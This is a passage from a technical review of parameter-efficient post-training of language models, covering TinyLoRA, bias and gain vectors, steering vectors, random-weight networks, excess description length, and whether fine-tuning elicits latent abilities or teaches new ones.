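| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | – | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Training a few hundred parameters was enough to recover most of the gain on the two instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model without instruction tuning, needed more, and even 100,000 parameters recovered only four fifths of its gain. The headline result is therefore weak evidence of how few parameters could turn a base model into an assistant.

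The answer also depends on the model family. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five parameters they barely improved. With 100 parameters, the 3B Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K and the 3B Llama 60%. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

Among versions of TinyLoRA with the same number of parameters, the arrangement of those parameters also affected performance. Giving each matrix fewer coefficients of its own worked better than giving large groups of matrices more coefficients to share. When matrices had to share, grouping them by depth worked better than grouping them by type.

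### Does reinforcement learning need fewer parameters?

Supervised training on GSM8K solutions brought the same model to only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, and explain this with an argument about information.

A written solution contains many details, such as wording and layout, that don't affect whether the answer is right. The next-token objective trains the model to predict these details along with the ones that matter, and the data doesn't mark which are which. A model with little trainable capacity therefore uses some of it on irrelevant details. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the only new information is whether each one is correct, which is at most $k$ bits for $k$ attempts at a problem. Over many attempts, the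 features of the text that affect the reward add up and the rest average out.

The argument is plausible, but counting bits does not quite establish it. Morris and colleagues sampled four solutions for each of 7,500 problems and went through the problems three times, so the rewards contained up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit parameters can store only 208. Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised training can fit all its information into the parameters. The important difference is that reinforcement learning optimizes them to give the most correct answers, while supervised training optimizes them to make the reference solutions most probable, which may lead to a different setting.

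If the untrained model really scores 88%, which is disputed, supervised training with 13 parameters made it worse. As with IA³, a lack of capacity can't explain a drop below the starting score. Training on the reference solutions would have to be moving the model away from a better way of answering that it already had.

*How Low Can You Go* supports the claim that very little information is enough. It replaces the gradients of reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization, which tries a setting, counts how many problems the model solves and uses the results so far to choose the next setting. Across ten models from four families, this matched or exceeded GRPO with up to four TinyLoRA parameters. When the search directly optimized accuracy under greedy decoding, it passed GRPO's final greedy accuracy on the 7B and 8B models after an average of 2,000 sampled solutions (at most 2,000 bits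 of feedback), while GRPO used 101,000.

But dense supervision, with a training signal at every token, can also work at this size. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning with far more parameters. They then trained a TinyLoRA student on its own text, using the teacher's probabilities for every token as the target. On mathematics, the student's training reward was on average 10% higher than with the same number of steps of direct reinforcement learning, which gives only a single bit of signal per solution.

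The more important factor may therefore be whether the training text resembles the model's own writing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised runs used solutions the model had not written, and that results might change if it had. Cai and colleagues found that steering vectors also did worst when the training text came from models unlike the student. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) trained Gemma-3 models on GSM8K solutions written in different styles, with 20 to 30 sizes of LoRA, and found that the number of parameters needed depends on the style. Supervised training of 13 parameters on the model's own correct solutions would separate the two explanations, but Morris and colleagues do not report such a run.

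### Rank-1 LoRA and the size of the model

Supervised training with a small adapter has worked well on a larger model. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1. They applied rank-1 LoRA to all seven matrices in every layer and compared it with full tuning.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Rank-1 LoRA | Full tuning | Recovery |
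|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.73 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 0.86 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 0.90 |

The lowest fraction is the least certain because AIME has only 30 problems and the gap between LoRA and full tuning is three problems.

This is consistent with the claim that supervised training fails at small sizes. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but that is still about 8 million, and Morris and colleagues found that supervised training works best with at least a million. Training one bias vector per layer in this model would involve only about 1/25 as many parameters as the adapter has.

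Ward and colleagues checked which parts of the adapter mattered. Removing all the attention parts lowered the scores, but not to the level of the untrained model. Removing the MLP parts did much more damage and left the model below its untrained score on one of the three benchmarks. The parts had been trained together, so this doesn't show how well either group would do if trained alone. They also tried using the adapter's directions as steering vectors, with inconclusive results. The vectors usually needed to be more than 50 times their normal size to have a noticeable effect, and at that size the model kept writing "Wait". This suggests that the adapter depends on adjusting its strength at every token, though a vector trained as a constant from the start might do better.

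The same kind of training has worked poorly on smaller models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on only 29 of R1's traces recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32B model, while the 1.5B and 7B versions made small gains or got worse. The smaller models got better at predicting held-out traces, so they learned to imitate the text without solving many more problems. Rank-1 LoRA also produced substantial gains at 32B, so the larger model's advantage can't come only from having more parameters to train under full tuning.

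One interpretation is that larger models already have more of the ability to reason at length. Morris and colleagues found a similar trend in reinforcement learning, where larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters to come within 5% of their fully tuned performance. But small updates can also work on small models. Sinii and colleagues greatly improved a 1.5B model using bias vectors and rewards for correct answers. The failure at 1.5B and 7B may be specific to imitating long traces from a much stronger model, which are especially unlike what a small model would write.

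### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether gains, biases or embeddings are special, one would train each of them, and a random control, on the same base model with the same data and algorithm. The number of parameters should be equal, which is easy to arrange in the 8B Llama:

| Trained part | How to get 131,072 parameters |
|---|---|
| Biases | One vector per layer, added to the residual stream |
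| Gains | The gain vector before each of the 32 MLPs |
| Embeddings | 32 new tokens, placed in every prompt |
| LoRA | Rank 1 on the attention output matrix of every second layer |
| Random control | 131,072 entries drawn from all the weight matrices |

Each method also needs its own learning rate. In the imitation experiments of Cai and colleagues, the rates for steering vectors were 5,000 to 20,000 times those for LoRA. Adewuyi and colleagues used a rate of 1e-6 for full tuning and up to 1e-2 for their smallest random subsets. For every method, including full tuning, the search has to continue until higher and lower rates both give worse results, and the rate should be chosen using problems outside the final test. Testing several random subsets would show how much the control's results vary.

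Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a language model. Yin and colleagues appear to come close, listing the gains at 0.0035% of their model's parameters, rank-1 LoRA at 0.0015%, and VeRA, which trains scaling vectors around fixed random matrices, at 0.0029%. But the LoRA figure must be wrong. LoRA's parameter count is proportional to its rank, and they list rank 32 at 1.55%, so rank 1 should be about 0.048%, or about fourteen times as many parameters as the gains. The shared learning rate, discussed earlier, is another problem with their comparison.

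*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) matches the parameter counts of most of its methods under supervised training, but those methods are LoRA and edits to activations, not gains, new tokens or random weights.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* made the best-matched comparison, using image and video generators. It trained steering vectors and a LoRA of the same size to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, with the same stored samples and number of updates for both. On three of the four models there was no detectable difference. On the fourth, a video generator, the vectors recovered 112% of the gain and LoRA 70%. LoRA recovered more than the vectors in supervised training on pictures of particular people and objects. The best small set may therefore depend on what the model has to learn.

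For language models, the closest comparison comes from two papers that happened to train the same number of parameters in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained steering vectors, which add a constant shift in every layer, with 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 parameters in total. Morris and colleagues trained the same number in one run, but used them to make small changes to every weight matrix. With greedy decoding, the steering vectors recovered 0.84 of the gain from full tuning, and the other run recovered 0.80. Both raised the average score by 17.8 points, but the exact agreement is a coincidence because the benchmarks and training settings differed. Still, the two methods gave about the same result at this size.

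## Does success with so few parameters show that the behaviour was already there?

Very different small sets of parameters recover most of the gain from post-training. The usual conclusion is that the base model already had the behaviour. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. Training a small set of parameters recovers the behaviour.
2. Training of this kind can only amplify or select features that the frozen network already has.
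3. The behaviour was therefore latent in the base model.

The scores support the first step, at least for mathematics. Sinii and colleagues take the second as a working assumption, and researchers rarely argue for it. One can test it by applying the same restricted training to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the network gains a useful behaviour, then either the training can build new behaviours, or the word "latent" covers behaviours that the network never learned.

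### Image classifiers made of random features

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) ran this test on ResNets, a family of image classifiers. BatchNorm has learned gains and biases like LayerNorm, but it standardizes each feature across a batch of images. In these networks it comes just before the ReLU, so the gain and bias together set how strongly each feature responds and at what threshold. Frankle and colleagues trained only these gains and biases and left everything else, including the output layer, at its random starting values.

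A 110-layer network trained this way reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Only 8,300 of its 1.7 million parameters were trained, and the frozen weights contained nothing learned. Training every parameter gave 93.3%, so the recovery fraction is 0.71, with guessing (10%) as the base score.

Larger networks did better. A 14-layer network scored 48%, a version 32 times as wide scored 73%, and one with 866 layers scored 82%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the right class was among the 200-layer network's top five guesses for 32% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The figure rose to 57% when Frankle and colleagues also trained the output layer, but training the output layer alone gave 2.7%.

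The networks achieved this partly by selecting among their features. Training pushed about a third of the gains close to zero, which switched those features off. As a control, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature in place of its gain and bias, and the best scores fell from 82% to 56% on CIFAR-10 and from 32% to 4% on ImageNet. Gains and biases therefore have an unusually large effect for their number, at least when the rest of the network is random.

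### How switching units off builds a function

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if only its biases are chosen to fit. For any desired accuracy, if the network has one hidden layer and that layer is wide enough, a suitable setting of the biases exists with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

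The proof relies on finding a suitable small network inside the large random one. The two-unit XOR network from earlier shows how:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) \;-\; 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Each unit has two input weights and one output weight. The weights are 1, 1 and 1 for one unit and 1, 1 and -2 for the other. Suppose every weight in a wide layer is a random number between -2.5 and 2.5. A weight lands within 0.05 of a given target with probability 0.1/5, or 0.02, and all three weights of a unit do so with probability $0.02^3$, or 0.000008. A layer of a million units therefore contains about eight close copies of each unit.

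Training only has to set the biases. One copy of each unit gets the required bias, 0 or -1. All the remaining units get a bias of -5, which keeps them inactive on all four inputs. The network then outputs at least 0.8 where XOR is 1 and at most 0.45 where it is 0.

In the two-unit network discussed earlier, no choice of biases could turn OR into XOR. In the random network, biases alone produce XOR because there are a million units to choose from. It would be odd to say that this network already "had" XOR, since it also contains an approximate copy of every other function that takes two such units, and all the information about which function to compute comes from the training. Picking out the right pair takes about 34 bits of information (20 for each unit, less 3 because any of eight copies will do), while writing down XOR's four outputs takes 4 bits.

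This construction also needs an enormous number of random units. With ten inputs instead of two, each unit has 11 weights, and only about one random unit in five billion billion would match. Williams and colleagues call the widths in their proof "exceedingly massive" and note that real training needs far fewer units, presumably because it can combine many that match imperfectly. In one experiment, they gave a random network 32,000 hidden units and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven tasks, such as classifying handwritten characters or pictures of clothing. On most tasks, training these 32,000 biases worked about as well as training all 25 million parameters.

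### Gains that reproduce a trained network

Tuning gains as well as biases lets a random network copy another network exactly. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) prove this in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*. With the right normalization gains and biases, a random ReLU network with $2l$ layers, alternately $d^2$ and $d$ units wide, can reproduce a target network with $l$ layers of width $d$.

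Two random layers, with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, take the place of each target layer. If the biases in the wide layer are large enough, every unit stays active for every allowed input, so the ReLU changes nothing. The two layers then multiply their input by

$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{d^2} g_k\, a_k b_k^\top$$

where $a_k$ is column $k$ of $W_2$ and $b_k^\top$ is row $k$ of $W_1$. Each product $a_k b_k^\top$ is a random $d \times d$ matrix, and there are $d^2$ of them. With probability 1 they are linearly independent, so some choice of gains makes them add up to exactly the target matrix. The biases of the next layer then remove the constant that the large biases introduced.

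The random network has about $d$ times as many parameters as its target, so matching a fully connected network of width 4,096 would take thousands of times as many parameters in total. If most of the random weights are zero, the factor falls to about $\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Giannou and colleagues also prove a version in which the random network is much deeper instead of wider.

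Copying a $d \times d$ matrix takes $d^2$ gains, as many parameters as the matrix itself has, so the gains encode the whole matrix. By the same count, the 4,096 gains before one of Llama's MLPs could specify an arbitrary matrix of at most 64 × 64. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to Llama, which has no trained biases and shares each gain among thousands of units.

### Random transformers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested small transformers with two random, frozen layers. They trained the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the unembedding matrix. The table gives test accuracy on four tasks. The last two columns show the wide network's accuracy with only the embeddings trained and with only the unembedding matrix trained.

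| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Embeddings only | Unembedding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recalling the value paired with a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Recognizing balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

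Training both the embeddings and the unembedding of the wide network solved all four tasks. Training only the embeddings solved three, and training only the unembedding solved none. In modular addition, training only the embeddings was enough to learn 68.3% of the training examples, but the network barely generalized to new ones.

The trained networks also resembled fully trained models internally, with similar attention patterns on the recall task and embeddings that formed a circle on modular addition. Zhong and Andreas attribute this to "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings confine the activations to a few directions along which the random layers happen to compute the right function. Wider networks have more directions available, which is why width matters so much.

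They conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before any training, and that the embeddings only make them accessible. This is the same three-step argument, applied to random weights. If the argument is sound, a random transformer has a latent ability to add ten-digit numbers, and finding a latent ability in a base model is little evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

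These experiments trained far more than one new token. For modular addition, the embeddings and unembedding have about 400,000 parameters. Random transformers were also poor at tasks with no simple rule. When Zhong and Andreas tested how well networks of width 128 could memorize random associations, the fully trained network learned 80.5% of them and the random one learned 4.5%. The fully trained network stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, and the random one stored 0.41. On simple children's stories, random transformers produced text that was grammatical but mostly nonsense, and they had to be much wider than fully trained models to predict the text equally well.

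For soft prompts, Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that pretraining is unnecessary in principle. Their network has a single attention layer with random weights, and its input is one token that represents a point $x$. To make the network approximate a function $f$, they take $n$ points $x_i$ with known values $y_i$ and calculate one prompt vector for each. The output is then close to

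$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

This is a weighted average of the known values in which nearby points count most, and $h$ sets how near they have to be. Attention already computes weighted averages, so Hsu and Lai only need prompt vectors that produce the right weights. They find each vector by solving a system of linear equations that has a solution for almost every choice of random weights.

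The prompt is in effect a table of the function's values, and it has to be long. By their error bound for fairly smooth functions, halving the error takes four times as many vectors if the inputs vary in two dimensions and 64 times as many if they vary in ten. With a single vector, the formula gives the same output for every input. The result is consistent with the earlier theorem by Petrov and colleagues that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among input tokens, because here there is only one input token.

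### What the random networks need

The second step of the argument is therefore false as a general claim. Scaling, shifting and selecting random features can produce functions that no earlier training put in the network. But the random networks had to be very wide or deep, and they usually needed thousands of trained parameters or more. Pretrained models have needed far fewer, down to 13 in the grade-school mathematics experiment by Morris and colleagues.

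This difference supports a better version of the argument, based on counting bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes, about half a line of text. No one could write a 26-byte program that reads and solves English word problems, so almost everything needed for the task must have been in the frozen weights. If the frozen weights were random, almost certainly no setting of the 13 numbers would solve the problems.

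The counting argument weakens as the number of trained parameters grows. One bias vector per layer in the 8B Llama takes up about 260 kilobytes, enough for a substantial program. Trained parameters store much less than their full precision allows. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures 3.95 bits per parameter for full fine-tuning. If a bias coordinate could store as much, the vectors would still hold about half a million bits, so we can't conclude from their size alone that they only select existing behaviour.

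How much information training stores depends on the method as well as the adapter's capacity. In the same paper, supervised training on two-digit secrets stored 92% of their information in the adapter, while reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was whether each guess was right, stored none. This makes it more plausible that vectors trained by reinforcement learning mostly select existing behaviour, whatever their capacity. Training on written conversations, as in the chat assistant experiment, provides much more information to store.

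Even a 26-byte update could do more than expose an existing ability, just as doubling one gain turned OR into XOR in the earlier example. Counting the trained parameters can show that a model already had nearly all the parts of a behaviour, but not that those parts already worked together.

### Measuring how much a model learned

Counting parameters gives only an upper limit on what training added. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the amount itself. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to encode them, so that an answer to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Less likely answers therefore take more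 bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and she has sent only the answers.

Some of that cost is for details that no model could predict. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; nL$$

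Here $p_{i-1}$ gives the model's probabilities just before it trains on example $i$, and $L$ is the finished model's average loss per answer on a test set. In practice, Alice and Bob are unnecessary, because the sum is the training loss over the first pass through the data.

Suppose there are three tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Every question has eight possible answers, so encoding an answer takes 3 bits if the model gives all eight equal probability.

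| Task | Cost of the training answers | Cost of 1,000 new answers afterwards | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows eight rules and must find out which one applies | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| The model must learn the answers to 100 unrelated questions, which come up at random | About 300 bits | About 0 | About 300 bits |
| The answers are random | 3,000 bits | 3,000 bits | 0 |

In the task with eight rules, each rule gives a different answer to the opening question, so one answer identifies the rule, and the model then predicts everything else. With 100 unrelated questions, the model needs 3 bits for each one the first time it appears, and no answer helps with any other question. With random answers, the model might memorize its training data, but this would not help it predict new answers.

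EDL makes "latent" a matter of degree. The fewer bits it takes to pick out a behaviour, the closer the model was to having it. How EDL grows with the amount of data is also informative. With the eight rules, total EDL stays at 3 bits, so EDL per example falls from the start. With the 100 questions, EDL per example rises until about 180 examples and then falls. It rises at first because the model has learned so few answers that they rarely help on the test set.

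Donoway and colleagues also say that a single yes-or-no answer can remove several bits of uncertainty, but this is true only when the answer is surprising. If one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and the rest predict "no", a "yes" identifies the rule and removes 3 bits, but it comes up only one time in eight. A "no" removes about 0.2 bits.

EDL depends on the training procedure, so a badly chosen learning rate can change the result. It also includes whatever the model learns about formatting, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Finally, EDL measures how much the model's predictions improve, not the mechanism behind the improvement, so a low EDL could mean either that training exposed an old ability or that it assembled a new one out of existing parts.

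### Eliciting and teaching in real models

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) uses EDL to distinguish eliciting a capability a model already has from teaching it a new one. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, eliciting a large fraction of the model's best performance took only a few bits from a single example. Teaching a model to perform about as well took orders of magnitude more information.

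Donoway and colleagues summarize results from companion experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, among others. EDL per token fell steadily with more data when the model already had the capability, and rose at first when it did not. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should.

In the most convincing test, the researchers first taught the model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol. A task that had previously shown the pattern of teaching then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the model had already learned. This is direct evidence for the link between prior ability and training that needs little information, which is only an assumption in the three-step argument.

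The experiments also show when a small adapter falls behind full fine-tuning. In elicitation, this happened once the model had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter. In teaching, the limit was above 1 bit. Elicitation still needs fewer parameters, despite its lower limit, because the model has much less to absorb. A capability that takes 100 bits to elicit would need 1,000 to 10,000 trained parameters, while one that takes a million bits to teach would need up to a million. The first range fits the finding in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training thousands to tens of thousands of randomly chosen parameters recovers 95% of the gap.

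If these limits also hold for biases, the 131,072 numbers in one bias vector per layer of the 8B Llama could elicit a capability that takes some 1,300 to 13,000 bits, or teach one that takes more than 100,000. Since either is possible, we would have to measure which they do. This would be fairly easy for the chat assistant vectors and for those that Cai and colleagues trained to imitate reasoning models, because both were trained with ordinary next-token prediction. But Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised training, so it does not yet cover vectors trained on rewards, which provide the strongest results for biases.

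### The missing control

None of these experiments compares a pretrained language model with an untrained copy of itself under the same restricted tuning. The random networks are mostly small models tested on toy tasks, and the large models are all pretrained. A proper control would train the same gains, bias vectors or token embeddings on the same data in one model with random weights, at various points in pretraining, and at the end of pretraining. The open model families Pythia and OLMo include checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so the experiment is feasible, but nobody seems to have published it.

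This control should use supervised training on conversations or worked solutions, because a random or barely trained model would never earn a reward in reinforcement learning. Each version of the model would also need a fully tuned counterpart. A random model would write nonsense after a few thousand conversations even if every weight were trainable, so its failure when only bias vectors are trained would be weak evidence about what those vectors can do.

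It would help to compare how well restricted training works on each pretraining checkpoint with an independent test of that checkpoint's abilities. The test could be whether the model solves problems after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, or whether it ranks the right answer to an instruction above an answer to a different instruction, a check Hewitt and colleagues ran on the base Llama-2. If restricted training only exposes latent behaviour, it should begin to work at about the point in pretraining where the model starts to pass such tests. If it already works on checkpoints that fail them, the tests may have missed an ability, or the trained parameters may be helping to build one.

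## Does ordinary post-training rescale and re-gate existing features?

Even if training a few vectors only exposes latent behaviour, full post-training can change every matrix and may reach the same scores in another way. Fully tuned models are better evidence of how full post-training works. Many developers release both a base model and its tuned version, so researchers can compare their weights and activations, and test how much of the difference a simple change to the base model reproduces.

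### How the weight matrices change

Rescaling should be easiest to find in the singular values of the weight matrices. These are the strengths of the channels that TinyLoRA works with:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the singular value of channel $k$, and $v_k$ and $u_k$ are its input and output directions. If post-training only rescaled channels, it would change the singular values but not the directions.

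He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found almost the reverse when they compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions and with versions that had learned to reason by imitating R1. In each matrix, post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values by about the same factor, and this factor hardly varied between layers.

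| Base model | Instruction-tuned, all matrices | R1 imitation, most matrices | R1 imitation, attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

Scaling every channel by the same factor doesn't favour any of them. In the instruction-tuned Llama and the 14B Qwen, the singular values barely changed. In the two mathematics models, a factor of 0.9 on both the query and key matrices multiplies their product by 0.81. This spreads attention a little more evenly, which He and Cao compare to a change of temperature. Weight decay also shrinks all the entries of a matrix in proportion, so it may partly explain the shrinkage.

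He and Cao tested whether the singular values matter by replacing the tuned models' values with the base model's, multiplied by a rounded version of the scaling factor. The instruction-tuned 1.5B model went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K and from 65.5% to 61.7% on a 500-problem MATH test. The reasoning version rose from 62.9% to 69.5% on GSM8K. Its average answer also shrank from 540 to 427 tokens, which helps because the test cuts answers off at 1,024 tokens. The instruction-tuned model scored zero when given singular values from a different base model of the same shape.

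So most of what instruction tuning changed must lie in the directions. He and Cao found that the two sets of directions rotate together, by nearly the same orthogonal matrix $Q$:

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (U_{\text{base}}\,Q)\,(\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,(V_{\text{base}}\,Q)^\top$$

Such a rotation does not rescale existing features. Take a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and rotate both sets of directions by 45 degrees:

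$$Q\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}Q^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are still 2 and 1, but the first output now depends on the second input, which changing the norm gains could not achieve. The units that follow receive a different mixture of inputs, which could amount to re-gating or to new computation.

He and Cao argue that the shared rotation preserves the "semantic space" from pretraining and encodes what post-training adds. To test this, they kept one set of directions from the tuned attention matrices and took the other from the base model. Accuracy fell to zero, then returned to 84.5% on GSM8K when they applied the matching rotation to the base model's set. But mixing the sets can cause errors even without any training. Flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together leaves a matrix unchanged, so combining sets from two separate decompositions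 can reverse some channels at random. The matching rotation also corrects those reversals.

Almost any small change to a matrix would also produce a shared rotation. Let $\Delta W$ be the change, and let $E = U^\top \Delta W\, V$. To first order, the amount of mixing between channels $i$ and $j$ has a part common to both sets of directions and a part by which the sets differ:

$$\text{common: } \frac{E_{ij}+E_{ji}}{2(\sigma_j-\sigma_i)} \qquad\qquad \text{difference: } \frac{E_{ij}-E_{ji}}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}$$

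A large matrix has many singular values close together. For those channels the first denominator is tiny and the second is not, so the common part dominates, even if $\Delta W$ is random. He and Cao mainly compared the base model with another base model, which differs from it far more than a tuned model does. A better control would add random noise of the same size as the post-training change. For now, the shared rotation mainly confirms that post-training changes the weights only a little, and it can't show what those changes compute.

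### Imitating a tuned model with constant vectors

Another approach is to test whether adding constant vectors to a frozen base model can reproduce a tuned version of it. This is a stronger test than training the vectors on rewards, because reward-trained vectors may score well without reproducing what the tuned model learned. Vectors fitted to the tuned model have to reproduce all of it, including side effects that the reward doesn't measure.

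The most thorough version of this test, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* from November 2026, used image and video generators, not language models. The generators start from random noise and refine it over dozens of steps, predicting at each step how the picture should change. The study added a trainable vector to the output of each block of the frozen base model and trained the vectors to make its predictions match the tuned model's, without using the reward. The same vectors were used for every prompt and every position in the picture, but early and late steps had separate sets.

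The fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain from reinforcement learning on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. They also reproduced the side effects. One model trained to please human raters kept 55.0% of its base model's colour variation, and the base model with the vectors kept 54.2%. Variety among pictures from the same prompt fell to 51.7% and 52.2% of the base model's, respectively. Vectors trained directly on the reward for two of the image tasks reached 103.6% and 104.6% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

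The vectors and the tuned models also seem to work through the same part of the network. In these generators, attention passes information from the words of the prompt to the parts of the picture. Restoring that information to its untuned state left the vectors with only 20.5% of their gain at drawing legible text and the tuned model with 26.4%.

Still, this does not mean reinforcement learning itself adds a constant. The group also tried the simplest constant, the average difference in activations between the tuned and base models. It recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain, and only 21.5% for legible text. On that task, the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to this average difference kept 96% of their benefit. A constant that reproduces the behaviour can therefore be quite different from the average change that tuning made. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions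 from the small size of the "instruct vectors" relative to the activation differences between Qwen's base and tuned models.

Supervised tuning gave a different result. The group taught an image model six fictional people using DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. The fitted vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. With the vectors, the model drew the right general appearance but a different person. However, this comparison changes the task as well as the training method. A new face is information the base model cannot have, whereas the reinforcement learning improved things the base model could already do some of the time.

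### Reasoning from rewards and reasoning by imitation

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in language models, with the same kind of task on both sides, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built hybrids of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. To do this, they sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories according to its activations. Typical categories are checking an intermediate result and going back to an earlier step. They then trained one steering vector per category in the base model.

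The hybrid writes an answer as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the hybrid adds the vector for that category about a third of the way through the base model's layers. A small trained network sets its strength.
4. The steered base model produces the token.

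The table gives the recovery fraction for six of the nine pairs. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models learned from rewards, the R1-Distill models learned by imitating R1, and QwQ learned first by imitation and then from rewards.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
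| R1-Distill-1.5B | -0.03 | 0.06 | -0.09 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gain for the four models that learned only from rewards. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for imitation, but that figure matches their results only if QwQ is included. The four R1-Distill models alone average 8.5%. The cleanest comparison is among the three 32B models, which all come from Qwen2.5-32B and score between 95% and 99% on every test. The hybrids recovered far more of the gain for the one trained only on rewards.

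Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while imitation teaches new steps. Learning when to use an existing step is re-gating, but in the hybrid a fully tuned model makes that decision at every disagreement. When the researchers instead picked the category at random for two of the models trained on rewards, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The experiment doesn't show whether the base model could make these choices by re-gating its own units or whether training had to build something new. It also leaves about half of the larger models' gain on the MATH problems unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that the low recovery for the imitation models could mean only that they failed to find good vectors.

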